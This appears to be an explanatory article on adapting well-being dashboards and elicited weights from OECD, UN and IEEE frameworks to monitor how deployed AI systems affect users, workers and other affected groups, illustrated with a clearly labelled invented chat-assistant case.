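# Monitoring deployed AI systems with a well-being dashboard weighted by the people affected

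## What well-being dashboards are and what monitoring AI would require of them

A well-being dashboard is a set of statistics about several aspects of life, such as income, health, safety and loneliness. A statistical office or international body publishes these statistics side by side instead of adding them into one total. Governments use them to see whether life in a country is getting better, and for whom. More than two-thirds of the 38 mostly rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now have a national framework, plan or survey that covers several aspects of well-being.

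A well-being dashboard might also serve a narrower purpose as a standing impact monitor, a permanent system for repeatedly measuring how deployed AI systems affect people's lives. Its designers would ask the people affected how much each aspect of life matters to them, and would examine the results for each group separately. But statisticians built dashboards for a different purpose, and dashboards are still designed for it.

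### Why statisticians looked beyond GDP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounting, warned long ago that nobody could infer a nation's welfare from its income. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, gives recent cases in which GDP rose while health or biodiversity declined. In Northern America, GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic. In Eastern Africa, median GDP per person rose from 509 to 846 dollars a year while an index of how intact the region's biodiversity is fell from 73% to 68%.

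The group also points out that GDP, as a measure of market transactions, captures free digital services poorly, and that much of their value will stay outside GDP even after the latest revision of the accounting rules. An AI assistant with millions of non-paying users could change many lives while barely changing GDP.

The group says AI could bring much faster productivity growth but also mass unemployment and the spread of new weapons, and that the gains and harms could happen at once. It calls it "myopic" to judge AI's merit to society by its contribution to GDP alone. It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes, but only after decades in which many people's living standards stagnated and working conditions worsened.

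### The basic terms, with a small example

An *indicator* is a single measured quantity, such as the share of people who say they felt lonely "a lot of the day yesterday". A *dimension* is a side of life measured by one or more indicators. In the OECD's *Reader's guide* to its well-being statistics, the dimension "social connections" includes loneliness, time spent with friends and family, and the share of people with nobody to count on in times of trouble. The UN group's loneliness question is about yesterday, while the OECD counts people who felt lonely most or all of the time over the past four weeks, so the two can give quite different figures for the same country and both be correct.

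A *dashboard* is a set of indicators shown side by side without being combined into a total. For example, a dashboard of two OECD averages would show that life satisfaction was 7.3 out of 10 in 2023 and that almost one person in ten had no friend or relative to count on in 2022–23.

A *composite index* turns such figures into one number. That takes two steps. *Normalisation* puts the indicators on a common scale, usually 0 to 1, so that life satisfaction becomes 0.73 and the share of people who do have someone to count on becomes roughly 0.90. Then each dimension gets a *weight*, the share of the total that it counts for, and all the weights sum to 1. If life satisfaction has weight *w*, the index is

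*w* × 0.73 + (1 − *w*) × 0.90,

which comes to 0.815 with equal weights.

In a hypothetical update a year later, life satisfaction has risen to 7.8, while the share of people with someone to count on has dropped to 85%.

| Weight on life satisfaction | Weight on social support | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.794 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.866 | 0.836 |

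With equal weights, overall well-being is unchanged, while with the other two sets of weights it has improved or worsened. The dashboard shows both movements whatever the weights are, but not whether people are better off overall, which the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes is a real drawback. Because the overall answer depends on the weights, their source matters a great deal. Researchers get *elicited weights* by asking people how much each dimension matters to them, or by inferring it from their choices.

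### What the 2009 commission recommended

Much of today's practice goes back to the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress, led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report*, published by the French statistical office INSEE, records that the commission gave its findings to President Nicolas Sarkozy on 14 September 2009 and urged statisticians to add quality of life, inequality and sustainability to the usual economic measures.

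The commission wanted both objective and subjective measures. Objective measures describe conditions an outsider can check, such as income, illness or years of schooling. Subjective measures are people's own reports of how satisfied they are and what they felt. Neither can replace the other, because people sometimes adapt to bad conditions and report that they are content, and others are miserable even though their objective measures look fine.

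The commission also wanted a measure of inequality next to every average, in every dimension and not only in income, because a mean can rise while most people are worse off. It asked for surveys that ask the same respondents about all the dimensions, because only such surveys can show whether poor health, low income and isolation affect the same people.

The commission said that sustainability, meaning whether today's level of well-being can last, should be measured separately from current well-being. It gave the example of a car, whose driver needs to know both the speed and how much fuel is left. A meter that combined the two into one value would be useless for either purpose. The point applies fairly directly to AI. A tutoring system could raise pupils' marks this term while their own skills decay, and a single score covering both would hide the decay.

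The car comparison explains part of the preference for a dashboard over a single total. The other reason is that a total requires weights. Adding health to income means judging how much of one is worth how much of the other. People disagree about this, and a single published number hides the judgment. The commission still left room for totals. It asked statistical offices to supply the data others would need to build different kinds of indexes, as long as the separate measures came first.

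### The OECD and UN dashboards

The OECD launched its Well-being Framework in 2011. It divides current well-being into eleven dimensions: income and wealth, work and job quality, housing, health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, subjective well-being, safety, work-life balance, social connections, and civic engagement. It assesses inequality through gaps between groups such as men and women, gaps between the top and bottom of a distribution, and deprivation (the share of people below some threshold). It covers resources for the future separately, as four kinds of capital (economic, natural, human and social), so that readers can check whether a country is improving present well-being at the expense of later years. The framework has more than 80 indicators. A companion web tool, the OECD's Better Life Index, lets visitors weight the dimensions themselves.

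The OECD sets a threshold for each indicator on its dashboard, a feature that matters a good deal for AI. A country counts as improving or deteriorating only if the change exceeds the threshold, which is 0.2 points for average life satisfaction and 3 percentage points for the share of people who worried a lot yesterday. The OECD records anything smaller as "no clear change". This is sensible for national statistics because surveys have margins of error.

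The UN group's dashboard is the newest of these dashboards. Member states asked for it in a 2024 agreement, the Pact for the Future, and the group published it in May 2026. It has 31 indicators in four components, and close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
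| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's hourly pay relative to men's, overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people outside work and education, environmental assets |

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP restricted its dashboard to outcomes. It left out what it calls enablers, such as technological capacity, research and innovation, because a dashboard is easier to interpret without them. Under that rule, a dashboard for AI could include chatbot users' loneliness or reading skills, but not the number of users. The rule is worth copying because AI companies already publish adoption figures, and these don't show whether anyone's life has improved.

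Loneliness is the only indicator of social cohesion among the 14 measures of current well-being, and the group admits that social cohesion involves more than loneliness. It also admits that its indicators do not fully capture mental health, and that its digital skills indicator does not show how digital opportunities and risks spread across the population. None of the 31 indicators is about AI, although the group expects AI to affect nearly every area of the framework.

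Governments have not adopted the dashboard yet. The UN (2026) reports that talks aimed at a General Assembly resolution resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, and that states still disagree on whether there should be a headline number. Some governments have started work before the dashboard is adopted. Mexico, for example, has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

### From countries to AI systems

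All of these tools describe countries. They can report how people in Portugal, say, are doing without explaining why. Nearly every difficulty with monitoring AI this way comes from two differences. The monitor has to describe the effect of particular systems, and the firms that make those systems have a stake in the result.

A serious harm can barely change a national figure. Suppose 5% of a country's people use an AI system, and using it raises the share of them who worry a lot on a given day by 20 percentage points. The national figure would rise by only one point, too little to count as a clear change under the OECD's threshold. Even if the figure rose by five points, the dashboard would not show whether the cause was the AI system, rising prices or a hard winter.

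The other difference is the firms' stake in the results. Governments have an interest in their own statistics too, and the UN group asks universities and civil society to run separate analyses where official bodies may have a conflict of interest. But a statistical office usually has some independence from the ministries whose work it measures. An AI developer controls the product, holds the usage data and can change the system's behaviour overnight. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, a proposal for judging AI by many-sided measures of how well people's lives go, note that companies have a financial motive to maximise the time users spend with chatbots, and that this motive grows as advertising arrives in AI assistants. Spending more time with a chatbot may or may not be good for the user.

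The closest existing precedent is a recommended practice for assessing how a single AI product affects well-being, issued in 2020 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write it, describe the process in *IEEE 7010*. The organisation that makes or deploys the product lists its likely effects and interviews users and other people it may affect. It then picks indicators for a dashboard from twelve domains, including health, work, community and satisfaction with life. It collects baseline data from these people and from a statistically similar population, measures again over time, uses the results to change the product where needed, and repeats the process.

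That is close to the kind of AI dashboard discussed here, and the comparison population is a serious attempt to isolate the product's effect. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that indicators designed for whole nations may not suit a product that reaches fewer people, and that tying a change in well-being to one product is hard, both in concept and in practice. The assessment is also voluntary, and organisations carry it out on themselves. When Schiff and colleagues wrote, there were no case studies of its use.

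Research since then has not filled the gap. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. Of the well-being studies, 54% were conceptual and only 28% were quantitative. The literature was split almost evenly on whether AI's effects on well-being were mainly negative (46%) or mainly positive (44%), which is roughly what one would expect when measurement is scarce. Few studies looked at subjective well-being or cognitive abilities, though these are among the first things to measure for chat assistants. The review's search ended in December 2024, apart from some later papers found through citations, so the balance may have shifted somewhat.

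### Five tests for a standing impact monitor

A national dashboard can do its job without passing all of the following tests. A standing impact monitor for AI cannot.

1. **It covers everyone affected, whether or not they use the system.** A survey of users is the easy option and leaves out the people who label training data, or who live beside a new data centre. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that only 1% of well-being studies dealt with effects of this kind, from the making and running of AI.

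2. **It shows trade-offs between groups.** The unit here is the *stakeholder group*: people whom an AI system affects in a similar way. National dashboards usually split the population by sex, age or education, and a system's winners and losers may not line up with any of these. Ruan and colleagues also argue that gains in one area should not hide serious losses in another. One device for this is a *floor*, a minimum level in one dimension that gains elsewhere cannot make up for.

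3. **It separates the system's effect from other causes.** Showing that an AI system, and not something else, caused a change in an indicator is called *attribution*. It requires some estimate of how the same people would have fared without the system. Ruan and colleagues found few studies that estimate the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health or on how well people's lives go.

4. **It reacts in time.** Several of the UN indicators run two to four years late, and a developer can replace a model several times in that period. Usage logs arrive within hours, but they cover only users and belong to the developer.

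5. **It stays informative once developers aim at it.** As soon as a score affects sales or regulation, firms have a reason to raise it by whatever means are cheapest. *Indicator gaming* means raising a published number without the improvement in people's lives that the number is meant to show. One partial defence is a *held-back indicator*, a measure of the same dimension that the monitor's operators do not disclose in advance to the firms under assessment.

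## Choosing whose well-being to measure and with which indicators

Some well-documented harms from algorithms fell on people whom a survey of users would have missed.

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025), a philosophical paper on choosing measures for AI impact assessments, gives two examples of algorithms that harmed people. An algorithm used from at least 2013 to score patients' health risks gave Black patients lower scores than white patients with the same symptoms, so the Black patients got less medical help. Probably few of them knew that the score existed. Navigation apps sent drivers through residential streets to avoid highway delays, and years passed before anyone dealt with the extra traffic. A survey of drivers would have missed most of the people living on those streets.

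At least five groups matter for a standing impact monitor, and each needs its own way of finding people.

| Group | How an AI system reaches them | Where a monitor could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users | They use it | Account lists, household surveys |
| Teenage users | They use it, sometimes on an adult's account | Schools and households, with parents' consent |
| Workers whose tasks it takes over | Their employer buys it | Employers, unions, labour force surveys |
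| People it judges | Someone else acts on its score | Records of the organisation that makes the decision |
| People living near data centres | They share water and electricity with it | Addresses around the site |

Residents near data centres are probably the hardest to connect to a particular product, because one site can serve many products. They still belong in the monitor because, as Luna Carmeno and colleagues note, data centres are often in regions short of water and compete with local communities for it.

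Even a careful assessment that looks beyond users can leave out people the system affects. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes a hypothetical company building an AI assistant that suggests games, reading and online content to parents of young children. The company consults regulators, local government, nurseries, kindergartens, civil society groups and parents, but not the children, even though it worries that they will spend less time with their parents or become addicted to screens.

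### An invented case: one assistant, three groups

This example and its numbers are invented. A year after its release, a company's chat assistant has 800,000 adult users and 150,000 users aged 13 to 17. Several large firms also use it to answer simple customer-service questions, while 50,000 employees handle the rest. Each person is counted in only one group, so an employee who also uses the assistant at home counts as a worker. The dashboard covers four dimensions of well-being: free time, skills, social connections and job quality.

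Job quality is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100. Teenagers answer the same questions about school, which is their main work. Before the release, all three groups averaged 60. A year later, adult users average 63, teenagers still average 60, and the customer-service workers have dropped to 42.

A survey of users alone would show job quality rising from 60 to 62.5. A survey that included the workers would still show a rise, to 61.5, because they are only 5% of the one million people. The monitor therefore has to publish each group's result separately. It also has to sample each group separately, because a random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about 50 of these workers.

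Nobody in the hypothetical case has lost a job yet. Real monitoring would have to keep tracking workers after they are dismissed. Otherwise, the workers' average well-being score could rise because the worst affected had left the sample.

### Testing how the system behaves

Once the monitor's designers know whom to count, they can test the system's behaviour, measure outcomes for the people it affects, or use statistics on the whole population. These three layers of measurement are easy to confuse because they share names. "Social relationships" can mean a grade for how a chatbot answers a lonely user, an average of what users report about their own lives, or a national statistic.

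The largest recent behaviour test is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released in October 2026. They took 26 sets of criteria from experts and existing benchmarks and turned them into 809 metrics. Each metric is one observable behaviour, desirable in 460 cases and harmful in 349. The test then runs as follows:

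1. A language model writes three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario gets a teenage and an adult version. In one, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose.
2. A second model plays the user for up to six turns and pushes the tested model towards failure, for instance by demanding a direct answer.
3. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. In the example, it looks for an invitation to the learner to weigh up the options.

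With ten models, that makes 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the two figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models differed far more in avoiding harm (from 29.8% to 68.4%) than in doing good (from 59.2% to 75.1%).

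The results for teenagers show why a monitor should keep individual measures visible. Overall, models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. But the pass rate for teenagers was 26.7 points lower on offering small steps that users could try for themselves, and 20 points lower on giving emotional support without encouraging dependence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that their design can't establish that age caused these differences.

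Nineteen outside experts checked the automated judge by reviewing conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent agreement, but it covers about 2% of the metrics. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn step by step, which is a problem because the models scored worst on learning.

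The judge assessed the same 240 conversations three times, and its verdicts differed for 17.5% of them, so a small change between two versions of a model may reflect only the judge's inconsistency. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, and came second on both desirable and harmful behaviour. The ranking may be fair, but a judge from outside the ten would remove any doubt about whether GPT-5.6 Luna favoured itself.

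The main attraction of behaviour tests is speed, since a monitor could rerun such a test on every new version of a model before many people had used it. But the tests don't measure how people's lives are going. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their metrics as proxies, and point out that passing a metric on supporting users' agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Because the simulated users are meant to provoke failures, the failure rates don't estimate how often the same failures happen in ordinary use. The tests also reach the models through the interface that software developers use, while finished products may have their own memory, instructions and safeguards.

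For the invented case, a more important limit is that ImpactBench covers only the effects of AI on the people who use it. No customer-service worker takes part in any of the conversations, so an assistant could pass all 809 metrics and still make those workers' jobs miserable.

The public website presents the scores as "AI nutrition labels" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall and an F for promoting learning and skill development. The F is a good reason to test users' skills, but it isn't evidence that those skills have declined.

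### Measuring outcomes for the people affected

Finding out whether skills have declined requires measuring people. The most detailed published procedure for doing this around a single product is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from 2020. Schiff and colleagues describe its five activities.

1. **Analyse and consult.** The organisation answers five questions: what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it wasn't meant for), who else it may affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. For a school product, it then consults pupils, teachers, parents and administrators.
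2. **Build the dashboard.** It picks indicators from twelve domains: affect (people's moods and feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain, and any changes it made to the original.
3. **Plan and collect data.** It decides whom to ask, by what method and how often, both for the baseline and for later rounds.
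4. **Analyse and improve.** It compares the rounds and changes the product where needed.
5. **Repeat.** It refines the indicators and the data collection, and can report the results internally and to the people affected.

The company in the invented case would ask customer-service workers about their jobs before the assistant arrived, and ask similar workers at firms that hadn't bought it the same questions. But popular chat assistants already have many millions of users, so it is too late to collect a baseline from before their release. A monitor that started today could only collect one before the next major version, or before an employer introduced the system.

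There is no known published application of the full procedure. IEEE (2020) issued the document on 1 May 2020, and that edition is still active. Its entry in the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7010-2020*, listed no use cases in May 2026. The worked examples in the literature are hypothetical, like the parents' assistant. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives another, in which a developer might learn from the assessment that its system could increase air pollution. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* plans guides, workshops and proposals for further standards to build on the document. Companies may have used the procedure privately, but there is no public evidence on whether it reveals harms they would otherwise have missed.

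At least one chatbot aimed at young people has been assessed, though nothing indicates that the assessment followed IEEE 7010. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) concerns an app from a spiritual wellness company. A member of the product team recalls that the company discussed many common-sense safeguards, then "brushed aside" them all in pursuit of a quick return. The same person found the outside researchers' written record useful as leverage in internal arguments. This is one person's account, but it suggests that outsiders' written findings can be useful even inside a company that doesn't want to hear them.

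IEEE 7010 leaves the choice of indicators largely to the organisation. Ruan and colleagues offer a shorter list, Flourishing Metrics, with six dimensions. For each dimension, they suggest questions to ask people and figures to collect from records or observation.

| Dimension | Examples of questions to people | Examples from records or observation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sleep quality, pain | Sickness absence, injuries at work |
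| Emotional | Life satisfaction, anxiety symptoms | Waiting times for mental-health care |
| Financial | Worry about normal expenses, job security | Debt, unemployment |
| Relational | Loneliness, belonging | Frequency of human contact, volunteering |
| Spiritual | Meaning and purpose, hope | Religious or contemplative practice |
| Planetary | Perceived quality of the environment | Air and water quality, emissions |

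The right-hand column lists figures that a monitor can follow in real time. Ruan and colleagues argue that these are needed as well as surveys, which are too costly and slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They warn that some of the figures are ambiguous. For example, if more employees use a mental-health service, their mental health may have worsened, or the service may have become easier to reach.

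None of the list's sample indicators covers skills or free time, which are probably two of the first things a chat assistant changes. Ruan and colleagues intend others to extend the list, and they have not yet tried it in the field. They also propose a formula for the flourishing gained per unit of resources, but using it requires knowing which changes the AI system caused.

### Using population statistics

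The OECD runs the Digital Well-being Hub, a project on technology and well-being, with the networking company Cisco. *New data for measuring the impact of new technologies on people's well-being* (Zarnic, 2025) lists the Hub's nine dimensions. They include knowledge and skills, work and job quality, work-life balance and social connections, which cover all four dimensions of the invented case. The Hub has an online questionnaire that anyone can fill in and a separate poll with representative samples. The distinction matters because people who volunteer for a questionnaire about digital life may not resemble those who don't.

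The poll's results are in the OECD's *How do people experience new technologies and generative AI?* (2025). In early 2025 a polling company questioned 14,611 people in 14 countries, about 1,000 in each except India, which had 1,500. Among the findings:

- 39% said that technology had strengthened their closest relationships.
- 38% reported more than five hours of recreational screen time a day.
- After long recreational screen use, 29% felt happy and a similar share felt tired.
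- More than 75% of respondents under 35 rated generative AI as useful.

Only the last of these is about AI, and it measures people's opinion of a tool. The other AI questions were about whether people found AI trustworthy and ethical, and how much they expected it to affect their careers. The question about relationships covered digital technology in general. Someone may find a chat assistant very useful while losing the ability to write without it, so a usefulness rating can't replace an indicator of skills.

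Zarnic also found that people with more than five hours of screen time a day had a higher risk of low mental well-being and low life satisfaction, and that the link was stronger among students and the unemployed. This could mean that screens make people unhappy, or equally that people who are unhappy or out of work spend longer on them.

The OECD itself advises caution in interpreting the poll. All the answers are self-reported, and the youngest age band is 18 to 25, so people under 18 are missing. Sample size is also a problem. With 1,000 respondents, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If 150 of them are aged 18 to 25, the margin for that age band is about 8 points. In a country of 50 million people, a poll of 1,000 would reach, on average, one of the 50,000 customer-service workers in the invented case.

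Population statistics are still useful as background. If young people who never use the assistant are also becoming lonelier, the assistant is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Population statistics can also reveal large changes in groups that nobody thought to sample.

### Justifying an indicator

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that collecting all of the hundreds of available measures only postpones the choice of indicators, because someone still has to decide which numbers matter when they conflict. They propose choosing indicators in two steps. First, designers take a *concept*, such as fairness, ask what purpose it serves in the situation at hand, and choose the *conception*, or more specific interpretation, that best serves that purpose. Then they break the conception into parts they can measure and give reasons for including each one.

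The main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. Fairness might mean that two groups get loans at the same rate, or that the bank makes the same share of costly mistakes with each group by lending to people who can't repay. Satisfying all such measures at once is mathematically impossible in nearly all cases. In simulations, equal approval rates could harm the disadvantaged group, because people in it received loans they couldn't afford, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have. If fairness here is meant to protect the worst-off people, the share of costly mistakes is the better measure.

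The same reasoning gives quite specific answers for the invented case.

**Skills** could mean the quality of the work people produce with the assistant, or what they can do without it. An employer may care mostly about the quality of the work, but a teenager at school is building abilities that later learning will depend on, so the monitor tests everyone on reading, writing and reasoning tasks without the assistant. It draws a new sample of 13- to 17-year-olds each year because the same teenagers would normally improve with age.

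**Social connections.** Loneliness is the usual indicator, but a chat assistant might make people feel less lonely while they see less of each other. Ruan and colleagues worry that this could damage people's ability to connect in the long run. The monitor therefore uses the share of people who spent time in person with friends or family on at least three days in the past week. This indicator would miss the benefit to a housebound person who feels less lonely thanks to the assistant, so a real monitor should measure both loneliness and time spent in person.

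**Free time.** This indicator is meant to measure the hours people can spend as they like. Counting all hours without work would record a dismissal as an improvement, so the monitor uses people's reports of how many hours they could use freely yesterday. Even this number may rise when someone loses a job, so it is safer to read it alongside job quality.

**Job quality.** *The Job Perception Inventory*, a questionnaire on working with AI, includes some relevant items, such as whether the AI system leaves the worker "only doing leftover work that actually bores me". That might happen to staff who get only the hard calls. Most such items make no sense before the AI system is in use, so they can't provide a baseline. The monitor therefore uses general questions about control, variety, strain and security, and could add the AI items later to help explain a change.

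Behaviour tests can supplement some of these indicators. ImpactBench has areas close to skills and social connections, but none that cover users' free time or the jobs of workers whose tasks an assistant takes over.

Earlier research is little help in predicting the results. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that studies of AI and well-being most often deal with social cohesion, inequality and employment, followed by health and income. Many of these studies are conceptual and present no data, including 64% of those on social cohesion and 66% of those on health. Effects on cognitive abilities and on job quality, including workers' autonomy and satisfaction, remain poorly understood, and Carmeno and colleagues call for more long-term research on how people use their time. Few studies involve the affected people in the research. There is also little research on residents near data centres, since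 fewer than 5% of the environmental studies looked at water use.

This leaves all four dimensions of the invented case without a solid body of earlier measurements. That gap is a reason to include them, but the monitor's designers would have to guess how large an effect to expect, and therefore how many people to survey.

The full results for the invented case, before the release and one year later, are as follows.

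| Indicator | Adult users | Teenage users | Customer-service workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time (hours a day) | 4.0 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 5.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Skills (test score out of 100) | 60 → 59 | 50 → 44 | 60 → 57 |
| Social connections (% who met friends or family on three or more days) | 70 → 70 | 80 → 74 | 70 → 68 |
| Job quality (score out of 100; school for teenagers) | 60 → 63 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 42 |

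These are before-and-after changes, and the assistant may not have caused all of them. Teenage users have gained half an hour of free time a day, but their skills score has fallen by six points and fewer of them see friends and family often. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much each of these matters to them.

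## Eliciting weights from the people affected

The simplest way to elicit weights is to ask people to rate how much each dimension matters to them. The OECD's Better Life Index is the best-known tool that does this.

### From ratings to weights

Visitors to the index's website rate eleven dimensions of life from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important"). Until an update in 2025, the scale ran from 0 to 5. The site calculates each dimension's weight by dividing its rating by the sum of the visitor's ratings. The OECD gives the example of someone who rates knowledge and skills 10 and the ten other dimensions 5. The ratings sum to 60, so knowledge and skills gets a weight of 10/60 (about 16.7%) and each of the others gets 5/60 (about 8.3%).

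Only the ratios matter, so a visitor who rates everything 10 gets the same weights as one who rates everything 5. Every rating starts at 5, so a visitor who changes nothing also gets equal weights, and the data can't show whether they thought the dimensions were equally important or weren't interested. The scale also keeps the weights close together. Few people want to call health or safety unimportant, and if a visitor rates nothing below 5, no dimension can get more than 16.7% of the total weight.

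In the invented case, the monitor asks a sample of each group to rate the four dimensions from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same ratings. The four ratings sum to 20 in all three groups, so each rating point adds 0.05 to a dimension's weight.

| Dimension | Adult users | Teenage users | Customer-service workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 8 → 0.40 | 4 → 0.20 | 2 → 0.10 |
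| Skills | 5 → 0.25 | 6 → 0.30 | 4 → 0.20 |
| Social connections | 4 → 0.20 | 8 → 0.40 | 4 → 0.20 |
| Job quality (school for teenagers) | 3 → 0.15 | 2 → 0.10 | 10 → 0.50 |
| Sum | 20 → 1.00 | 20 → 1.00 | 20 → 1.00 |

Teenagers put 0.70 of their weight on skills and social connections, which both got worse for them, and only 0.20 on free time, which improved. Workers put 0.50 on job quality, where their score fell from 60 to 42. If the monitor applied the adult users' weights to the workers, job quality would count for only 0.15. The weights alone don't show how much better or worse off each group is overall, because that also depends on how the monitor normalises hours, percentages and test scores.

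Real respondents within a group would disagree, so a monitor should convert each person's ratings to weights before averaging them. Averaging the ratings first gives more influence to people who use high numbers. Suppose one person rates two dimensions 10 and 10, and another rates them 1 and 3. Converting first gives weights of 0.375 and 0.625, while averaging first gives about 0.46 and 0.54.

### What 130,000 visitors chose

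By the end of 2017, the Better Life Index had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their ratings. In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) analysed these ratings for the OECD. Health got the most weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Safety, environment, housing, jobs, income, community and civic engagement got noticeably less.

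Men gave more weight to income than women did, and women gave more to community and work-life balance. Older users gave more weight to health, safety, housing and civic engagement, while younger users gave more to life satisfaction, work-life balance, jobs, income and community. Health came first in Europe and life satisfaction in North America. Users in South America put particular weight on education, jobs and civic engagement, and those in Asia and the Pacific on safety and work-life balance.

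These differences are real but small. With eleven dimensions, the average weight is 9.1%. In a regression on 27,242 responses from 2014, men gave income 0.64 percentage points more weight than women did, and people aged 55 and over gave work-life balance 1.2 points less than people under 25 did. Sex, age, region and conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in any weight. A monitor therefore can't use the customer-service workers' ages and sexes to guess what they want, and has to ask them. The groups in the invented case disagree far more than any demographic groups in the OECD data, and real groups that an AI system affects in different ways may turn out to have fairly similar weights.

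Balestra and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not representative. Women made up 41% of users, compared with about 51% of the population of OECD countries. Only 10% of users were 55 or older, while 32% were between 25 and 34. Users were also probably well educated, and the site had no way to detect whether someone had submitted several sets of ratings. Balestra and colleagues chose not to correct for age and sex because doing so could make other biases worse. For instance, in a country where women are better educated than men, giving women's ratings more weight would skew the sample further towards educated people.

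Wording may also have affected the results. Governance came last in the early results, and an OECD data editor told Scientific American that the label "democracy" might have scored better. He also suspected that people with firm views about "money" react differently to the more abstract word "income".

A more basic weakness is that users never face a trade-off. They rate each dimension separately, and Balestra and colleagues acknowledge that users may not realise the site treats the ratings as relative. If a teenager rates social connections 8 and free time 4, the site counts a given improvement in social connections as worth twice the same improvement in free time. She may have meant only that friends are very important and free time fairly important.

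### Methods that make people choose

Researchers have several other ways to obtain weights, and they differ in what they demand of respondents.

| Method | What respondents do | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each dimension separately | Minutes per person | Almost everything looks important |
| Fixed budget | Share out 100 points or euros | Minutes per person, with more thought | People may answer about what money can buy |
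| Choices between lives | Repeatedly pick one of two described lives or changes | Longer surveys and statistical modelling | Answers that sound good; hypothetical situations |
| Life-satisfaction regression | Report their circumstances and satisfaction, never a weight | Large samples, though existing surveys may do | Correlation may not reflect cause |
| Citizens' panel | Study the issue, discuss it and agree | High per person | Few members; confident speakers may dominate |

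A fixed budget forces a trade-off because every point given to one dimension has to come from another. Becchetti, Corrado and Fiaschetti, whose work Balestra and colleagues summarise, asked readers of three Italian newspapers to divide 100 million euros of public money among the dimensions of Italy's official well-being framework. Health received the most, followed by education and training. Respondents' political orientation and education were the main influences on their answers, a hint that they were partly answering a question about government. Someone can value her free time highly and still see no reason for the state to spend money on it, so a monitoring survey should use points instead of euros and ask about respondents' own lives.

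A much smaller exercise shows how easily a weighting process can leave out the people affected. In *Welzijn.AI*, van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025) had four people divide 100 dollars among requirements for a chatbot that monitors the well-being of elderly people. All four gave something to safe data storage, a help desk, practice sessions and a gradual flow of conversation, but the two who stood in for informal carers disagreed about how important it was for the system to ask regularly for consent. None of the four took part as an elderly user. Twenty elderly people assessed the design in a separate exercise, but they ranked the chatbot's social traits and did not allocate dollars.

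Researchers can calculate weights from the choices people make instead of asking for the weights directly. In the most thorough example, *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans about 126 aspects of life. Respondents first rated their current level of an aspect from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from that level, such as four more points of one aspect or a few more points of another.

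Suppose a teenager in the invented case prefers two more points of social connections to four more points of free time. If *s* and *f* are what a point of each is worth to her, then 2*s* > 4*f*, so *s* is more than twice *f*. If she chooses free time when offered five points of it instead, then 5*f* > 2*s*, so *s* is less than 2.5 times *f*. Her two answers place the ratio of *s* to *f* between 2 and 2.5. Her ratings implied a ratio of exactly 2, so they were roughly right. A monitor could run this check on a few hundred people in each group.

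Benjamin and colleagues needed about 300 choices per person on average because they covered 126 aspects of well-being, which make 7,875 possible pairs. A dashboard with four dimensions has only six pairs, so a monitor could probably manage with a couple of dozen questions per person.

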